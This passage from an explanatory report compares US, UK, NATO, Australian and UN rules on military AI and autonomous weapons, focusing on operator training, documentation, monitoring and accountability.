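The offices also have fewer people than they did. The operational test office decides how the services collect data and test changes once a weapon is in use. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered.

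In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were following the department's responsible-AI guidelines. Three of the ten officials it surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Some were at an early stage, so some officials may not have known about monitoring because it hadn't been decided yet. The ten projects are also too few to represent all of the Pentagon's AI projects.

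Officials told the auditors that more staff who knew the guidelines would help them. The Pentagon division that manages education on responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026. The auditors wrote that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Careers, courses and a new command

The services are still creating the jobs that this training is for. The Navy set up an enlisted occupation, or rating, for robotics specialists in 2024, and the Army announced an AI specialism for officers in December 2025. In October 2026 the Naval Academy announced a school for computing, cybersecurity, AI, robotics and autonomous systems, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). We can't tell from a job title or a new school what an operator will learn about problems such as false alarms or a frozen screen. For Maven, at least the planned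 length of the operator course, eight hours, is public.

More career fields may follow. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A 30 November memo from Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics, and 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

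Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command already shares the services' duties under Directive 3000.09, including certifying operators, so the new command could plausibly do the same for drones. One headquarters could hold every drone crew to the same standard and quickly pass lessons between services. The risk is that the same organisation would be responsible for building uncrewed systems rapidly and for deciding when its operators were ready.

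The command still needs authority from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support there as weak. The November memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate the authorities he already has.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. As of 5 December, the latest published version was still the one from 2023. By law the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, and they may well see a new version before the public does.

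The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran. In a letter of 12 June he warned that weakening safeguards in the rewrite could lead to friendly fire, and that the United States could lose the use of bases in an allied country after a single such incident. He also thought enemies might try to provoke an incident by manipulating hastily fielded systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). People outside the Pentagon can't tell why the deadline was missed, but it may mean that officials are being more careful than he feared.

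The memorandum also gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum should train staff to use AI according to the rules and keep them up to date on what current AI can and can't do. It is unclear whether the curriculum exists yet, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it.

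Even a good curriculum of this kind would be general. It could teach operators that models often fail in new surroundings, but not that version 4.1 of their model, say, misses trucks under netting. If it is also short, it might even make operators more likely to trust a model too much, as Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests.

Two other provisions could help crews more. One ordered standard methods for testing and verifying AI, also by 3 October, including methods for high-security systems already in use. Standard tests would make it easier to compare one software version with the next, though some of the methods may be classified. The other requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It is mainly a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, but it should also mean that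 an official hears about every significant update, though the official would still have to tell the crew.

### Targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 for the first time since September 2024, makes these provisions more important because it anticipates AI starting actions while humans monitor. According to NDTV, its new chapter on the future raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems".

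The doctrine warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. The chapter tells staff officers that monitoring is coming but doesn't specify what the person monitoring should be able to see or how long they should have to object. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the newest edition available to the public is from 2018.

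A chapter about the future is also easy to overinterpret. The Joint Staff attributes the changes to a multi-year process that included exercises and war games, and the revision gives more attention to reducing civilian harm. Still, Directive 3000.09 would not fill the gap if AI planning software starts an action, because the directive applies to weapons.

### Pressure to approve systems faster

Hegseth has been shortening the path from factory to unit. In July 2026 he ordered a new portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to senior leadership, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported. On 28 September he signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises its main instructions:

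- Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while staff complete the longer-term documentation.

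Delay is risky, though, because a base without a working counter-drone weapon may lose people to a cheap drone while it waits for the paperwork. Under the memo's sensible training rule, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. The memo doesn't change the rules on operational use.

Interim approvals are the weak point for operators, because the error rates and tested conditions that a crew needs on the first day could be in documentation that staff finish later. Counter-drone crews, like Patriot crews in 2003, work with many friendly aircraft nearby and few real threats. An interim approval could require a one-page list of known errors and untested conditions, which would take an afternoon to write if the tests have been done.

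Reusing another service's approval raises a similar problem. A detector that passed in the desert is still "the same system" in a snowy forest, but it isn't clear that this is the same use. That distinction matters more for learned models than for guns. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

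### Is the directive good enough?

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes. But it called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, and noted that the 2023 version was not radically different from the 2012 one.

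Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, was defending his own work. He didn't dispute that the changes were modest. He explained that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one was due. According to Breaking Defense, he also said the directive bans no particular weapon and doesn't cover early laboratory work or field experiments. The exemption for experiments affects training, because a crew might try out a prototype before the certification rules apply.

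He defends the approach in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), writing that the right way to govern military AI is to keep humans responsible for it, through a chain of command that runs down to the person using the weapon. He thinks updating the directive makes sense given how fast the technology is changing, and that a new version could be easier for the public to understand. He is much less sure that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy.

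Human Rights Watch objects to the weapons themselves, so even excellent training for every operator would not answer its objection. Horowitz's defence depends on adequate training, because holding a commander or operator responsible makes sense only if they understood what they were switching on. The directive asks for that understanding, but outsiders can't see whether a service has ensured it, and since the cuts to the test office there are fewer insiders to check.

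### Bills in Congress

Congress may write the directive's review process into law and add to it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which is close to the record of similar missions that soldiers asked for in the Army's survey. It would make the operational test office responsible for checking the weapons, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

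The draft borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which is more specific than the directive about what operators should see. A weapon would have to provide enough information about its status and "decision logic" for operators to understand and oversee it. It would also have to record target data, that logic and the operators' actions for review after an engagement. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the manufacturer of a learned model with no rules to display could argue that it can do little to meet them.

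The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, but it would cover the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 does not. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

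Neither version is law. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed, and committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees. The Senate language is largely based on a bill co-written by Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee.

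## What do other countries and international texts require?

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does little for the crew of an unarmed camera drone. On paper, the UK's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), does more for a British crew, because it also applies to planning tools and to software that recognises objects in drone video. NATO, Australia and the countries meeting at the United Nations have produced much shorter texts, and only some of them mention training.

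### Who is accountable in Britain

Every major part of the UK Ministry of Defence, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each part's board must also send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, a yearly statement on the ethical use of AI, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from developers to an operational unit, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it.

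Who approves each use of AI depends on its risk rating. The organisation itself approves uses with minor or moderate risks, and defence-wide committees approve those with major risks. The most serious go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Teams rate the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. If the main safeguard is an operator who checks every label, a system could be rated low-risk because of a check that people did badly in many experiments.

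The ministry also accepts that the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Managers must name the people responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, they must set out where humans are involved and who is accountable, and review this if the use changes. Under a rule like this, someone would have been answerable for the overly broad criteria behind the Tornado shootdown.

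The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations have one of these senior officers, and that the officers don't test or certify systems or run operations. An officer could truthfully report that a training process exists without knowing whether any particular crew learned anything from it.

### What British teams must document and teach

In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice. The table applies some of the requirements to the snow flight, in which a crew flies a desert-tested drone over a snowy road.

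| Subject | Requirement | Strength | On the snow flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating envelope** | Define it and communicate it to risk owners and operators. | Must | The crew hear "desert, dry ground, daylight". |
| **Known errors** | List assumptions, known errors and weaknesses in the information that accompanies a model. | Should | The software may arrive without a warning that it labels some buses as trucks. |
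| **Surroundings** | Monitor whether the system is still inside its envelope. | Must | Someone has to notice that snow is outside it. |
| **Updates** | Test old and new behaviour, and involve users in the testing. | Must | Developers check that version 4.2 still finds trucks, as well as that it ignores dust. |
| **Uncertainty** | Design models to give measures of uncertainty that each audience understands. | Should | The crew may see only a raw confidence score. |
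| **Interface** | Design it so that users can understand the system's behaviour. | Should | A screen that freezes without warning might still pass. |
| **Other sources** | Identify alternatives when AI advises an operator. | Should | The team may not have named a second source. |

The rule on updates is stronger than its American equivalent because it involves users in testing retrained software. The rule on known errors is weaker. Developers must supply relevant information with every model, but the ministry only recommends that this include known errors. The ministry says that operators, among others, must be told about the envelope, but it doesn't say this about the errors, so a list of errors could reach the programme office without reaching operators.

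Of all these texts, JSP 936 comes closest to describing the training the Patriot crews lacked. The ministry calls it "essential" that training cover a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual cases that put the crew under strain and make them fall back on other ways of working. Users should learn to calibrate their trust in a system under different conditions. But "essential" is neither a "must" nor a "should", so it isn't clear how firmly the ministry could hold a unit to it. Separately, staff "must" receive appropriate training and supervision until they are sufficiently competent. When the ministry published the policy in November 2024, it had no set competency profiles for any AI role, so each organisation had to decide what "sufficiently" meant.

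The ministry doesn't promise operators a reason for every output. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain a learned model's individual decisions in terms a person can follow, and it relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall. This is realistic, and experiments on explanations suggest that crews may lose less than expected by going without them. But a crew judging single vehicles without explanations needs the system's error rates for the conditions it is flying in.

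The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't comply may adapt its requirements after assessing the extra risk. In October 2025 it said its progress was at a "formative stage". Over half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, which is useful but won't teach an operator to recognise a lost link on the screen.

The ministry committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026. Version 1.1, from November 2024, still appears to be the latest. Part 2 is still not public, although the ministry has told its staff that a template model card is available internally. Developers and suppliers can read the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, covers a system throughout its life.

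### Pressure on the British policy

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. JSP 936 doesn't require this, and a commander might provide the human involvement that the policy does require by setting limits before launch. So the change might not need a new policy, but operators would judge the plan rather than the target, and the loosely worded passages on training would matter more.

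After the UN talks in November, defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the UK's existing position to Parliament. He said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons which detect, select and engage targets need human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that on 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Under JSP 936, teams must record where all training data came from. They should also show that the data suit the equipment, for example by using images from sensors like those on the British system. Footage from a cheap Ukrainian quadcopter may not be suitable for training a larger drone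 that flies much higher, and the crew would need to know about that mismatch.

### NATO and Australia

In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, which describe people's role only in general terms. Allies should develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply", as quoted on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Another principle is that AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". None of the six mentions operator training, and each ally applies them through its own procedures.

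A common certificate could make the principles more useful. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. British officials must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before their forces use it, and a shared certificate would save them some of that work. But the certificate would still have to state the conditions in which the AI was tested, or a Norwegian crew might assume that it covers use in snow.

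Australia published a defence AI policy in March 2026. Its main requirements are that AI be lawful, follow Australia's values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. According to an article in The Cove, the policy doesn't yet give commanders an operational standard. The article describes an officer who receives a target recommendation at 02:47 from an allied country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to decide. The officer has to ask the legal adviser whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

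The article proposes procedures that units could try now. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a warning about any doubtful data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. The legal adviser would ask five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. A strike based on AI advice would trigger an after-action review that records the model, its confidence and the checks people made.

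These ideas are sensible, but they come from one author and appear to be untested. In the scene, the legal adviser has 30 seconds, or six for each question and its answer. Reading out "0.94" may also make people trust the figure more than they should, since it could come from tests in another country. The unit could add the test conditions as a fifth item, and ask the analysts about independent evidence hours earlier, while they are still building the case.

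### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is short and not legally binding, but it covers all military AI, including software that only gives advice.

Two of its commitments concern operators. States should train the people who use military AI, or who approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". States should also develop the AI with data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent to and auditable by their relevant defence staff. Including those who approve its use is a strength, because the people at Central Command who expected Maven to flag old intelligence were not firing weapons themselves. The documentation commitment has the same gap as the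 American directive, since each state decides which staff are "relevant".

By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United Kingdom and Australia but not China or Russia. The count may have changed since then. Endorsing states don't have to submit to any inspection, so an endorsement shows only what a state has promised.

### The United Nations text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, most recently in a Group of Governmental Experts that had to agree every word by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, has three passages that matter to operators:

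- States should make sure that testing, and guidance, training and instructions for commanders and operators, lead to an understanding of a weapon's capabilities and limitations.
- They should take measures against automation bias, "as much as possible".
- They should provide understandable interfaces, written guidance, and training in what the autonomous functions can and can't do "in the anticipated circumstances of their use".

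The Patriot crew in 2003 drilled on generic threats, so training for "anticipated circumstances" would have been an improvement. Directive 3000.09 goes a little further by including what an enemy might do. Under the draft's stricter rule on limits, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A weapon that behaved like Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation vehicle, which exceeded its delay limit when a message failed, would probably violate this rule.

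The weakest area is traceability, the ability to work out afterwards what a system did and on what basis. At a meeting in January 2026, some participants noted that previously agreed wording on traceability, predictability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The December draft would require states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, but it wouldn't require a log, so investigators could have no record to work from.

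The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a machine-made transcript of that week's talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains one late change. Because understanding is difficult to guarantee, states would instead make sure that a weapon *can* be understood. In 2003, someone could have understood how loose Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was, but the crew did not, and the weaker wording would not have required anyone to tell them.

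Austria said that other late changes also weakened the text. At a meeting the following week, its delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Turkey said for the record that the text creates no new obligations and should not force anyone to share source code or training data (United Nations). That reading would protect companies, but it would not necessarily prevent crews from being told error rates.

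The final version may be wider than the American rules in one respect. The chair recorded that the group characterises an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore probably count as autonomous even if its crew normally picked them. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone could be classed as semi-autonomous and so not need the senior check on training.

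In November the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the text. Their conference ended on the 21st with a two-year plan to develop an instrument, and the experts will recommend its legal form later (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Most countries at the conference also supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and delegates changed "negotiate" to "develop" after some objected (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

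The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had called for negotiations in October. Operators will gain nothing from the process before late 2028 unless their governments voluntarily adopt the training measures. Russia supported the consensus but wants each state to decide how people control these weapons, so common standards for training or displays look unlikely.

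### How the texts compare

| Text | Does it bind? | Does it name operator training? | Does it name documentation? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Directive 3000.09** | Yes, within the Pentagon | Yes, and each service certifies it | Auditable data sources and records of decisions | Senior officials, for some weapons |
| **UK JSP 936** | Yes, within the ministry, with room to adapt | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | The organisation itself, reporting to the second permanent secretary |
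| **Australian AI policy** | Yes, within the defence department | Not in its three main requirements | Not in its three main requirements | The department, including its own legal reviewers |
| **NATO principles** | No | No | Traceability, in general terms | Each ally |
| **Political Declaration** | No | Yes, for users and those who approve use | Yes | Each state |
| **UN draft, December 2025** | No | Yes, for operators and commanders | Instructions for staff, but no records of the model | Each state |

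Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and Australia but not the United States, imposes some related duties. States must review whether new weapons are lawful, and commanders must make sure that their troops know their legal obligations. An operator who knows the law may still not know what errors the software makes, such as confusing buses with trucks.

It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets needs a new legal review each time developers retrain or replace the model. An article in The Cove recommends that Australia require one after such changes. Repeating the full review after every monthly update would be slow, so reviewers would need a quick way to tell which changes affect how the software picks targets to recommend.

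### Ukraine, Israel and China

Ukraine has had a separate branch for uncrewed systems since 2024, along with many drone schools, so a good deal is public about how its pilots learn to fly. Much less is public about how they learn to judge target-recognition software. That training matters now because, as Semafor reports, Ukraine's AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link. The pilot has to decide before the link drops whether the software is likely to find the right target.

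Israel's military says its targeting systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove. Its account of Lavender describes what analysts had to do before a strike, but not how the military trained them to do it, how long that took or whether anyone tested them on wrong entries. The officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham described their work, which is a poor guide to what their courses covered.

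China supported the UN text in September, but reliable public information about Chinese operators is scarce. State media's demonstration of the Atlas swarm doesn't show what the operator knows about the drones' mistakes. Outsiders can't currently tell whether Chinese crews are better or worse prepared than American or British ones.
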